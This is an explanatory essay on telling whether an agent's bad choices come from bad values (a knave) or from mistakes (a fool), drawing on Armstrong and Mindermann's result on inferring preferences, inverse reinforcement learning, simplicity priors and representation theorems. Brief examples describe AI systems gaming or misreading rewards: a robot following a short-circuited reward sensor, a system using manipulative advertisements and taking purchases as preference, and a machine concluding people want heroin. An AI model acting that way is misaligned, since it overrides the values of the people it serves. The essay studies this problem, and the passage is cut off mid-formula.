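# Knaves and fools: how to infer an agent's values from imperfect behaviour

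## What does it mean to call an agent a knave or a fool?

Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all face some version of the problem of inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. The problem is hardest when the observer thinks the agent is behaving badly, because the fault could lie in the agent's aims or in how it pursues them. An agent is a knave if its aims differ from those the observer considers good, and a fool if its aims are good but it pursues them badly because of false beliefs, poor reasoning or weak execution.

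An official in a river town declines engineers' request for money to build a flood wall and spends the money on roads instead. Three years later, the river floods the lower streets. She may have declined because she cares little about the town and a good deal about a reputation for thrift, which may win her a post in the capital. Perhaps she cares about the town as much as anyone in it, but had seen river records covering only a short period and thought a flood unlikely. Or she may have had the right records and the right aims, but mistakenly compared the whole cost of the wall with the damage expected in a single year, even though the wall would have stood for decades. A neighbour who knows only that she refused and that the town flooded cannot tell which explanation is right.

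### The basic terms

An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake. The official who cares about the town wants dry streets, and she wants a wall only as a means to them, so she would accept a cheaper offer to divert the river instead. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, including what would happen with or without the wall. Her choice depends on both, so an official who cares little about the town may make the same choice as one who cares a lot, if she thinks a flood is much more likely.

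Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, expressed these ideas mathematically. They represent an agent's values as a reward function, $R$, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of a situation and an act. The agent's policy, $\pi$, specifies what it would do in every situation. The town has seen what the official did in only one situation, but her policy also includes what she would do if the wall cost half as much, if the river had flooded the year before, or if a newspaper were asking questions.

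Armstrong and Mindermann use the term planner, $p$, for whatever turns an agent's values, $R$, into its policy, $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. A planner may have no foresight, despite its name. It includes all of the agent's biases and lapses, along with whatever good sense the agent has. It also includes false beliefs, since Armstrong and Mindermann list them with forgetfulness and limited planning among the ways in which people fall short of rationality. This notation therefore describes the official with the short records and the official with the botched sum in the same way, as having a good $R$ and a faulty $p$.

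A decomposition of an observed policy is a planner and a set of values that together produce that policy. Each story about the official is a candidate decomposition, and all of them fit the one decision the town has seen. But they may imply different decisions in other situations. The misinformed official would build the wall after reading better records, while the thrifty one would keep declining as long as she thought nobody would blame her.

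The remaining term is regret, which measures how much worse a policy does, by given values, than the best available policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$, and $V^{*}_{R}(s)$ is the expected total under the best policy for $R$. Because both are expectations, bad luck doesn't add to regret. Suppose floods were very rare on this river and the money did more good on the roads. Then declining was the best policy by the town's own values, so the official's regret was zero despite the flood, and she was neither a knave nor a fool. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made a similar allowance in judging character. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he held that "Virtue in rags is still virtue," meaning that a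 generous person too poor to do much good still deserves full approval.

Regret also depends on whose values are used to calculate it. A skilful knave has little or no regret by its own values but a lot by the observer's. A fool has a lot of regret even by its own values, which are roughly the same as the observer's.

Both words are harsher than the ideas they stand for. If misleading records deceive an official, she counts as a fool here even if she reasoned faultlessly from them, because by the true odds her policy served her aims badly. A knave doesn't have to wish anybody harm. An official who knows exactly what the river may do, and sincerely puts concerts before safety, is a knave to an observer who puts safety first, and the observer is a knave to her. A knave may also be clever. In *A ‘Sensible Knave’?*, Pigden discusses a figure from Hume's moral philosophy, an intelligent and selfish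 person who feels no aversion to the thought of villainy. Hume reluctantly conceded that injustice can be a rational strategy for such a person, and on that account the sensible knave doesn't lack any skill that could be taught.

An agent can be both a knave and a fool. If the thrifty official believed that a flood would do her career no harm, and then lost her post over it, she had values that the town would reject and served even those badly. Other cases are harder to classify. *Enemies vs Malefactors*, an essay about people who exploit the communities around them, proposes that reality does not divide cleanly into malice and negligence. On this theory, most such people are not explicitly malicious even in their own minds, perhaps because other people are good at reading intent and could detect the malice. The thrifty official might tell herself that engineers always exaggerate, and believe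 it because it suits her. In the notation, the false belief is part of $p$, but $R$ caused it. If a colleague talked her out of it, she might soon adopt another convenient belief.

### Why the verdict matters

If the official was misinformed, the town can show her the longer river records. If she miscalculated, it can lend her an engineer or give such decisions to someone else. Better records won't change what the thrifty official values, and she may use them to decide when to sell her own house by the river. Information helps an agent pursue whatever aims it already has, so a briefing that corrects a fool's mistake can make a knave more dangerous.

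Taking the decision away from the official works in every version of the story, so a town that wants only its wall may never need to know why she declined. Her reason matters when the town decides whether to retrain, promote or prosecute her. Legal judgments often depend on the state of mind behind an act, and many crimes require a guilty mind.

The difference between a knave and a fool is sharpest in decisions about promotion, because promotion depends on trust. *Whom Do We Trust?*, a paper on how people assess one another, argues that trustworthiness consists of competence, predictability and responsiveness. Competence means having the needed abilities and being able to choose how to apply them. Responsiveness is the willingness to do what the other person is relying on one to do. A fool falls short on competence and a knave on responsiveness. The two failings call for opposite treatment,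 because training makes the fool fit for a larger post but gives the knave more skills to misuse. Predictability, on this account, includes having the right reasons as well as being reliable. A long record of good service is therefore not enough to establish it, since the official may have served well for years only in matters where thrift happened to be in the town's interest.

The verdict also helps predict what an agent will do in situations nobody has observed. The thrifty official will probably skimp on dam inspections too, if few people notice them. The misinformed official will probably do well wherever her information is good. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this use of inferred beliefs and goals with AI systems in mind, since no safety evaluation can cover every situation a system will meet. It assumes that a world model,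 an internal picture of how the world works, guides the agent, and it derives bounds on what the agent might do in a new environment. These bounds limit how precisely an observer can predict the agent from behavioural data alone, so even an observer with a good theory of the official has to allow for a range of things she might do next.

Finally, a new official, or a machine trained on the old one's record, could learn from her by copying her choices or by working out her aims and pursuing them afresh. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that engineers often prefer to learn the aims, in the form of a reward function, because the learner may have to outperform the person it learns from, act in places that person never worked in, or be open to inspection. These reasons assume that the aims are worth having. A successor who copies the official who botched the sum will repeat her mistake, while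 one who adopts her aims and does the arithmetic correctly will build the wall. It would be better to copy the thrifty official's choices than to adopt her aims, because a successor who pursues those aims with more skill will neglect the town more thoroughly than she did, and hide it better. An observer who wrongly assumes that the official who botched the sum chose well will also conclude from the outcome that she did not mind a flood. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against inferring that people who miss a goal they could have reached wanted to miss it.

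### How far one act can count

Bayes' rule is the rule in probability theory for revising belief in the light of evidence. Let $K$ be the hypothesis that the agent is a knave, $F$ the hypothesis that it is a fool, and $a$ the act that the observer has seen. For two rival hypotheses the rule takes this form:

$$\frac{P(K \mid a)}{P(F \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid K)}{P(a \mid F)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(F)}$$

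The odds of knave against fool after the act equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a knave was than a fool to act that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. The formula therefore has no separate term for the damage from the flood. A ruined town makes people angrier at the official than a wet cellar would, but it is evidence that she is a knave only if a fool would have been less likely than a knave to run so large a risk.

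Some invented numbers show how little a damning act may prove. Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking that one bad official in five is a knave, which makes the odds one to four. Suppose also that a knave would decline the wall nine times in ten and a fool six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the odds rise to three to eight, and the probability that the official is a knave goes from 20% to about 27%. Now the neighbour learns that every spring she carried her own furniture upstairs. If half of all knaves would do that and only one fool in twenty, the new ratio is ten, and the probability jumps to about 79%. (Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that, among knaves and among fools alike, moving furniture and declining walls are independent of each other.)

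The second calculation depends on an assumption about what fools are like. An official who thinks a flood unlikely has no reason to move her furniture, but one who knows the danger and got the sum wrong does. If the second kind is common enough that two fools in five would carry the furniture upstairs, the ratio falls from ten to 1.25 and the probability of knavery ends at about 32%. From the same two acts, the neighbour now reaches nearly the opposite verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how a result bears on a hypothesis often depends on auxiliary assumptions that link the two, and here the auxiliary assumption is a theory of how people go wrong.

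The starting odds also matter. Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity explains, is in effect advice about how to set them. Hume was cautious about single acts for a different reason. He treated actions as signs of a person's lasting dispositions, but a single action, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his view, is fleeting and may not represent the character behind it. The formula compares only the hypotheses included in it. An official who was both knave and fool, or merely unlucky, may fit the record better than either pure type.

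The likelihood ratio can also be one, in which case the observer learns nothing, however long they watch. A chess example in the comments on Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* shows how. A commenter imagined a tournament of a hundred chess programs that all play by the usual rules but have different preferences. A "bishop keeper" would most like to checkmate its opponent with both its bishops still on the board, and would rather be checkmated with its bishops than without them. The commenter thought that a strong rival could guess such preferences from the early moves. Armstrong replied that the example supported his view, since a program that holds on to its bishops might want to keep them, or it might want to win but overvalue them because of bad programming.

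Many chess programs judge a position partly by adding up points for the pieces, usually about three for a bishop and five for a rook. A program that gave a bishop six points would refuse to trade one for a rook. So would a program whose goal was to keep its bishops, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart from these refusals alone. Reading the code might not settle the question immediately either, because the six could reflect the program's goal or a bad estimate of how much a bishop helps it win.

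Another commenter doubted that talk of values fits every case, and asked what values a retractable pen has. One answer in the thread was that such talk properly applies only to things that predict the consequences of their actions and pick the action that scores best, as a chess program does, and is at most a convenience for anything else. By that standard the chess program is a favourable case, but the ambiguity remains even there.

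When a chess program can force checkmate by giving up a bishop, it should do so if it wants above all to win, and refuse if it would rather keep its bishops. But this choice reveals what the program wants only if it can see the checkmate coming. The commenter who had proposed the tournament later recognized this difficulty. Even when the program is one move from winning, someone can call any move it plays a mistake by claiming that it couldn't see that far ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem is general, since for any values and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from those values.

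## Can complete knowledge of behaviour tell us which one it is?

Suppose the town knew the official's whole policy, not just what she did about one wall. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows this and also knows how the environment responds to every act. It can already predict whatever she does next, so it would learn nothing by watching her longer, yet it still can't work out her values from her behaviour alone.

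### Any values fit any behaviour

The theorem behind this claim is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial. A planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always outputs $\pi$ satisfies the equation, and it counts as a planner because the definition doesn't require planners to be sensible.

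Suppose the official has a single choice, whether to build the wall, and she declines. If she cares about the town, building is worth +1 to her and declining −1. If she is a knave, the values are reversed. A planner determines what she does under each set of values, so only four planners are possible: one gets her what she wants, one gets her the opposite, one always builds and one always declines. Her choice fits four of the eight combinations of planner and values. If she cares about the town, her planner either gets her the opposite of what she wants or always declines. If she is a knave, it either gets her what she wants or always declines. An observer who began with equal confidence in all eight combinations therefore still has even odds between knave and fool.

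The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy at all will do so given some set of values. Someone who insists that the official is perfectly rational can therefore always find values by which each of her acts was right. A comment on Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the extreme example of a friend who gets drunk and knocks over a dresser. If the friend is assumed to be perfectly rational, it follows that the friend planned all of it.

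In the language of probability, the observer lacks a weight for each planner:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs, and the observer can't calculate it without $P(p)$, the probability of each way of turning values into acts. Suppose the town rules out the two planners that ignore the official's values, and thinks there is an 80% chance that her planner gets her what she wants. If it starts with even odds on her values and then sees her decline, it should be 80% sure that she is a knave. If it had put the chance at 50%, it should be 50% sure. In both cases, the town's confidence that she is a knave equals the probability it assumed for her competence.

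Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an ought from an is without an extra premise. They call this premise a normative assumption. It may concern which values are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and we can't infer it from behaviour alone.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer who can't be certain might still act on a best guess. Suppose a machine takes over the decision about the wall and tries to serve the official's values. If it guesses wrongly that she wanted the wall, it builds it and gets a reward of −1 when it could have had +1. Its regret is 2, the largest possible in this example. Tossing a coin is safer, since the expected reward is 0 under either set of values and the regret is 1.

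The machine can't do better than that in the worst case. If it builds with probability $q$, its regret is $2(1-q)$ if she wanted the wall and $2q$ if she didn't. These add up to 2 for every $q$, so the larger of them is at least 1. The general result has the same form:

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

Whatever policy the machine follows, under some reward function it does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a different problem, in which a machine sees a reward signal that may be faulty in any way. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot may be following a false signal if it stands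 in the shower, but the same is true if it bakes cakes instead. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Any policy's total rewards under the two add up to a constant, so whatever the robot gains on one it loses on the other, and the larger of its two regrets is at least their average.

Armstrong and Mindermann adapted the result by treating a faulty planner as a kind of corruption between values and acts. NeurIPS (2018) accepted their paper and published its reviews, in which one referee thought that this step took little work and advised them to stress their result about simplicity instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proved a similar bound for regret measured as a proportion of the attainable value. When the set of possible reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of that value in the worst case.

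These are worst-case bounds. An observer with good reason to think that hardly anyone wants the town flooded can expect to do much better, but that reason is a normative assumption.

### Why more experiments do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a reward function from observed behaviour, has other, much less troublesome ambiguities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorts them into two groups. Representational ambiguity arises mostly because the same values can be written on different scales. An agent that assigns four outcomes the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment like one that assigns them 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so nobody needs to tell the two apart. This group also includes an agent with the same reward for everything, which may do anything. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment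 may not reveal the difference between two sets of values. A mouse that turns left in a maze may like what is on the left or dislike what is on the right, and a psychologist can find out which by rebuilding the maze.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose the environments can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a small number of experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) contains a related result for a noisily rational agent, which picks better options more often but not always. Watching such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future, reveals its reward function up to a constant.

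Both results hold the planner fixed. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every experiment, and Cao and colleagues assume a particular kind of noise. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the general pattern in terms of behavioural models, which are functions from rewards to policies and so are what this report calls planners. Once the observer has chosen a model, two rewards are indistinguishable exactly when they produce the same policy under it. Some models leave more ambiguity than others, but an observer can say precisely how much each one leaves.

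The ambiguity between knave and fool remains even with complete knowledge of behaviour, because it comes from the planner. An observer who rebuilds the maze, or offers the official a cheaper wall, learns only what the agent does in one more situation, which the complete policy already covers. Every decomposition that fits the complete policy predicts the same result in every possible experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count this as a third kind of ambiguity, worse than the two that Amin and Singh described.

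### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Scientists also face rival theories that make identical predictions, and they usually dismiss the sillier ones readily. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of invisible angels who push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment will count against this theory, but it is needlessly complicated, so Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, lets us reject it. The same principle ought to let us reject the theory that an official secretly wants nothing, or that she hates everything she does.

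Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives more weight to planner–reward pairs with shorter programs before considering any evidence. They construct some absurd decompositions, which they call degenerate, and show that these have very short programs. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for whatever the policy $\pi$ would do in a situation and 0 for anything else. The negative of a planner, $-p$, treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its reverse, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The table applies the three degenerate pairs to the official and adds a fourth pair that reverses her true planner and values.

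| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores her values |
| Greedy, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do, in each situation, exactly what she does there | She takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Not to do whatever she does | She takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| Mirror, $(-p, -R)$ | The reverse of her true values | As if she wanted the reverse of what she wants, with all her usual mistakes |

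All four pairs produce her exact policy. The mirror pair is the most disturbing because it keeps every detail of the true account. If the official loves the town but got the sum wrong, her mirror image wants the streets under water, reliably picks whatever looks best for keeping them dry, and gets the sum wrong too.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. Any pair that fits the policy can be turned into the policy by a short instruction, namely to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs: wrap it in a planner that ignores its input, say, or in a reward function that pays out for obeying it. Put together, these give, for each degenerate pair $d$,

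$$K_L(d) \;\leq\; \min_{p(R)=\pi} K_L(p, R) + c$$

where $K_L$ is complexity in the programming language $L$, and $c$ is the most that these conversions can add.

The language matters because someone could rig it. If the single character "0" stands for the official's true planner and values, and every other pair has an enormously long name, the true pair is by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions are simple and $c$ is small. How small $c$ must be is a matter of intuition. The NeurIPS referee complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on its constant. If the constant were large, the referee argued, the result would mean little, because a vast number of pairs would count as among the simplest.

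Within such a language, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ of the minimum and that the mirror pair lies within $c$ of the true one. A difference of $c$ can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, so if writing the minus signs took ten bits, the version without them would get about a thousand times the weight. But it isn't clear which version that is. A programmer can write the same planner to maximise a benefit or to minimise a loss, in programs of about the same length, so the length doesn't show whether the number in the program stands for something the official wants or something she wants to avoid.

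#### What remains a conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity, but it doesn't show where the true pair lies. If the true pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones slightly more complex, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that any decomposition people would endorse is well above the minimum. They label this a conjecture and give mostly qualitative arguments for it.

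First, human error is intricate. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full decomposition has to specify the size of such effects for each person and purchase, and account for why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that someone endorses therefore contains information about that person as well as about the agent. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one,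 which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

Intricacy alone proves little, because a human's policy is also enormously complicated, and the true pair could be very long and still be the shortest way of producing it. If something like wants and a faulty way of pursuing them generate the official's behaviour, the shortest program for it might well contain both. The long search isn't decisive either, since physicists haven't finished their theory and few people conclude from this that simplicity has misled them.

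In a later restatement, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the whole policy. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about mistakes. In the indifferent and greedy accounts the official never makes one, and in the anti-greedy account she loses exactly one point at every step. The account that people would endorse includes details of where she goes wrong and by how much. If a short procedure could compute those details from her policy, they would add almost nothing to the length of the program, and simplicity might be enough to identify the endorsed pair. If no short procedure can, the endorsed pair has to be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a procedure or proved that none exists. The NeurIPS referee first objected that the submitted paper did not justify this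 assumption, then found the explanation in the reply convincing.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair is slow because it runs the policy once for every possible act, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a faster version in which the planner reads the reward function's program and takes a shortcut. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent account in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

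In physics none of this would matter much, because somebody who believed in the angels would predict the same orbits and build the same satellites. Values are different because observers may act on the values they infer. The commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* who described the drunken friend also imagines a machine that watches someone drink coffee every morning. It concludes that they would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it, so it helps them give it up. By the same logic, it could conclude that people want heroin, since anyone who tried it would behave as though they did, and that they are making a mistake by not taking it.

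### One mechanism, three readings

The problem arises even with simple agents. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent called H in a world with three buttons. H presses button B(0) each turn. If an outsider presses button X, H switches to pressing B(1), and a second press of X switches H back. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's whole algorithm, so an observer who knows it knows everything about how H behaves.

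H may value presses of B(0), in which case X interferes with it, much as coercive brain surgery would with a person. It may value presses of B(1), in which case X frees it, like someone released from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change what H enjoys, so that H always does exactly what it wants. Suppose H runs for ten turns, X is pressed once after the fourth, and each press that H values scores a point. H scores four if it values B(0), six if it values B(1), and ten if X changed its tastes, so its regret is six, four or zero respectively.

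Someone who wishes H well should leave the button X alone if H values B(0) and press it at once if H values B(1). If H's tastes change with the button, that person needn't care whether to press it.

Advertising raises the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product, and naively conclude that they like it. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the advertisement served the buyer's wants or overrode them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling an influence an override when it puts people in situations where their behaviour leads to high regret, judged by their own values. An observer can apply that test only after deciding what those values are.

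### Does anything else settle it?

Readers of Armstrong's essay objected that H has no values at all. One said that even a thermostat has more going on inside it, since it measures the temperature and has a setting that people can change. Another agreed that one can describe anything as if it had a utility function, just as one can describe any solar system as revolving around a planet by adding enough epicycles. But this reader thought that no such description was the true one, and that some only made the calculations easier than others. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those people haven't examined, behave rather like H and its buttons, because they change in response to considerations that may or may not be relevant.

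The protest is fair to H, and Armstrong opens his essay by saying that no agent has values unless one makes strong assumptions about its rationality. But it doesn't help the observer tell which pair is correct without making assumptions. Saying that only things that predict consequences and choose the best have values restricts the permitted planners, which is itself an assumption about $p$. The restriction is also weak. The official in the greedy pair compares the rewards of the available acts and takes the highest, so she already chooses the best, and a small change to the planner would make her predict consequences too.

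#### Learning

A more promising objection is that agents learn. The commenter who had proposed the chess tournament later imagined a toddler seated in front of a cupcake and a cricket. The toddler first eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth repetition reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. The change over fifty repetitions suggests that the toddler wanted the cupcake, which a single choice could not establish. The crying and smiling then begin to count as evidence too. The commenter called the premise that agents learn an "online learning assumption" and thought it more likely to be true of people than full rationality.

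Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out how much an observer can learn from such a premise. In the simplest version of their model, an agent picks repeatedly from the same set of acts while an observer, who never sees the rewards, guesses at them. Suppose first only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which act is best simply by guessing, at each step, that the agent values whatever it did last. If the agent's total regret over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, an observer who acts on these guesses has total regret of at most $1 + f(T)$, because the observer is always just one step behind the agent.

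The observer can't learn the rest of the reward function this way, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee it. If an official settles on building walls and never tries anything else, her behaviour doesn't show whether she thinks diverting the river would be nearly as good or a disaster. A noisily rational learner reveals more, because how often it picks the second-best option depends on how close that option is to the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that if the level of noise is known, an observer can recover such a learner's whole reward function by counting its choices, with an average error that shrinks over time.

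Both guarantees rest on the assumed model of the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann's notation covers learning because the description of a situation can include the agent's entire history. The mirror pair therefore covers learning too, by describing someone who gets steadily worse at getting what they want. The heroin user's choices also settle into a pattern, and most observers would hesitate to infer the user's values from it, so this description is less perverse than it sounds. An observer must still decide whether repetition is teaching the agent what it likes or trapping it in a habit, which is the original problem of separating values from failures to act on them.

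#### Looking inside

Perhaps, then, the observer should look inside the agent. A policy describes only what an agent does, and two agents with the same policy may have different internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, which Bob can beat only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he is so confident. She calls in both cases, even though the rewards for calling and folding under one motive are the exact opposite of those under the other.

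Now suppose that someone can read Alice's program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The first version seems greedy and the second loving, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Labels in a program can be misleading, and a brain has no labels.

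Armstrong developed the point in *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals its behaviour, white-box access reveals its algorithm, and structured white-box access reveals an algorithm whose parts are correctly labelled, for example as "beliefs" and "preferences". Labelling the parts again requires assumptions. Armstrong suggests assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This would work for the official with the short records, who changes her mind as soon as she reads longer ones. It might fail for the official who believes, because it suits her, that engineers exaggerate, since she may hold on to that belief as stubbornly as to any value. A commenter raised the possibility that no part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences, and that onlookers compute them from the whole algorithm.

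Research on artificial neural networks suggests that even inferring the algorithm is less secure than it looks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of a certain type. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different parts of this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and a single part could be interpreted in several ways. The researchers also tested two rival algorithms for XOR by altering the network's internal states, and both algorithms perfectly predicted the resulting outputs.

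In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, an observer can match any neural network to any algorithm if the rule for translating between them can be as complicated as the observer likes. Most researchers allow only linear rules, which is an assumption about how networks store information. It may be a milder assumption than one about what somebody wants, because researchers can test it on networks they built to run a known algorithm. Internal evidence can therefore rule out many explanations, but only when combined with an assumption of this kind.

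#### What people add

In everyday life nobody would need Alice's program. People would watch her on another evening, when she knew what Bob was holding, and see whether she still let him win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but say it relies on large normative assumptions, such as that someone who knowingly folds the better hand isn't simply confused. Since people often agree in their judgements of one another, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, and that these go beyond a preference for simplicity. Philosophers have proposed what these assumptions might be, such as that other people are largely reasonable, and computer scientists have built some into algorithms.

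An assumption strong enough to give an answer can still give the wrong one. If the town assumes that officials usually get what they want, it can discard the mirror pair. But in the one-choice example it must then conclude that anyone who declines the wall probably didn't care about the town, so it mistakes fools for knaves. To recognise a fool, the town needs a premise about how people go wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer rewards from behaviour, found relatively little work on whether people fall short of the best choice because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are irrational.

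## Can choices separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

The town could make the strong assumption that the official's planner is perfect, so that she works out the expected value of each option from her beliefs and values, then chooses the best. This rules out the official who miscalculated, but the town still has to distinguish the one who had seen only the short river records from a knave.

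### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose the wall costs 20 and would prevent all the damage if the river rose. The misinformed official gives a flood a probability of 0.01 and, like the observer, puts a weight of 1,000 on the town's loss. Her expected loss without the wall is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is less than the wall costs, so she declines to build it. The thrifty official has read the right records and gives a flood its true probability, 0.1, but she puts a weight of only 100 on the loss. Her expected loss is also 10, so she declines too. With the true probability and the observer's values, the expected loss is 100 and the wall is worth building. The misinformed official shares those values, so her regret by her own values is 100 − 20 = 80, while the thrifty official has no regret by hers.

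Varying the price of the wall won't reveal which official the town has, because both would build it for anything under 10. If the engineers offered a low bank that prevented half the damage, both would pay up to 5. Every such choice depends only on the product of the probability and the weight, so any pair whose product is 10 predicts the same behaviour.

### Betting on the river

To separate the two factors in the product, the observer needs a choice that depends on the probability of a flood but not on the town's loss. A side bet seems to be such a choice. Suppose somebody sells tickets that pay 100 into the town's budget if the river rises. The flood causes the same loss whether or not the official buys a ticket, so the loss doesn't affect the decision. The misinformed official will pay up to 1 for a ticket and the thrifty official up to 10.

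Representation theorems turn this idea into a general method. Each theorem starts from an agent's preferences between options and a list of conditions on them, called axioms. One typical axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that there is a probability function and a utility function under which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the American statistician Leonard Savage produced the classic examples. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) explains that in both, only one probability function fits the preferences, and only one utility function apart from the choice of scale.

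Ramsey measured utility first. He needed an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss, which he called "ethically neutral". If the official doesn't mind whether she wins the better of two prizes on heads or on tails, she must think heads and tails are equally likely. If she is then indifferent between a middling prize for certain and a coin toss for the best or the worst prize, the middling prize is halfway between the other two in utility. Once the observer has a scale of prizes, he can infer the official's probabilities from her bets on the river. If she is indifferent between a sure prize worth 10 and a ticket worth 100 if the river floods and nothing otherwise, she gives a flood a probability of 0.1.

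Savage's approach compares events directly. The official chooses between winning a prize if the river rises and winning the same prize if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. The misinformed official will prefer the bag if it holds more than one red ball, and the thrifty official will prefer it if it holds more than ten.

### The prize has to keep its value

All this assumes that the prize is worth the same to an official whether or not the flood comes. That may not be true of the thrifty official, because she wants people to admire her careful budget and nobody will look at it in a flood year. Suppose each unit in the budget is worth 0.1 to her in a flood year and 1.1 in any other year, while the misinformed official values it at 1 in both. The ticket that pays 100 is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 to the thrifty official, and each unit she pays for it is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9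 × 1.1 = 1. She will pay up to 1, as the misinformed official does. She will still refuse the wall at 20 and build it for anything under 10.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general recipe. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world $s$, and $u_s$ her utility function in that state. For any other probabilities $\tilde{\mu}$ that rule out no state, set

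$$\tilde{u}_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\,u_s$$

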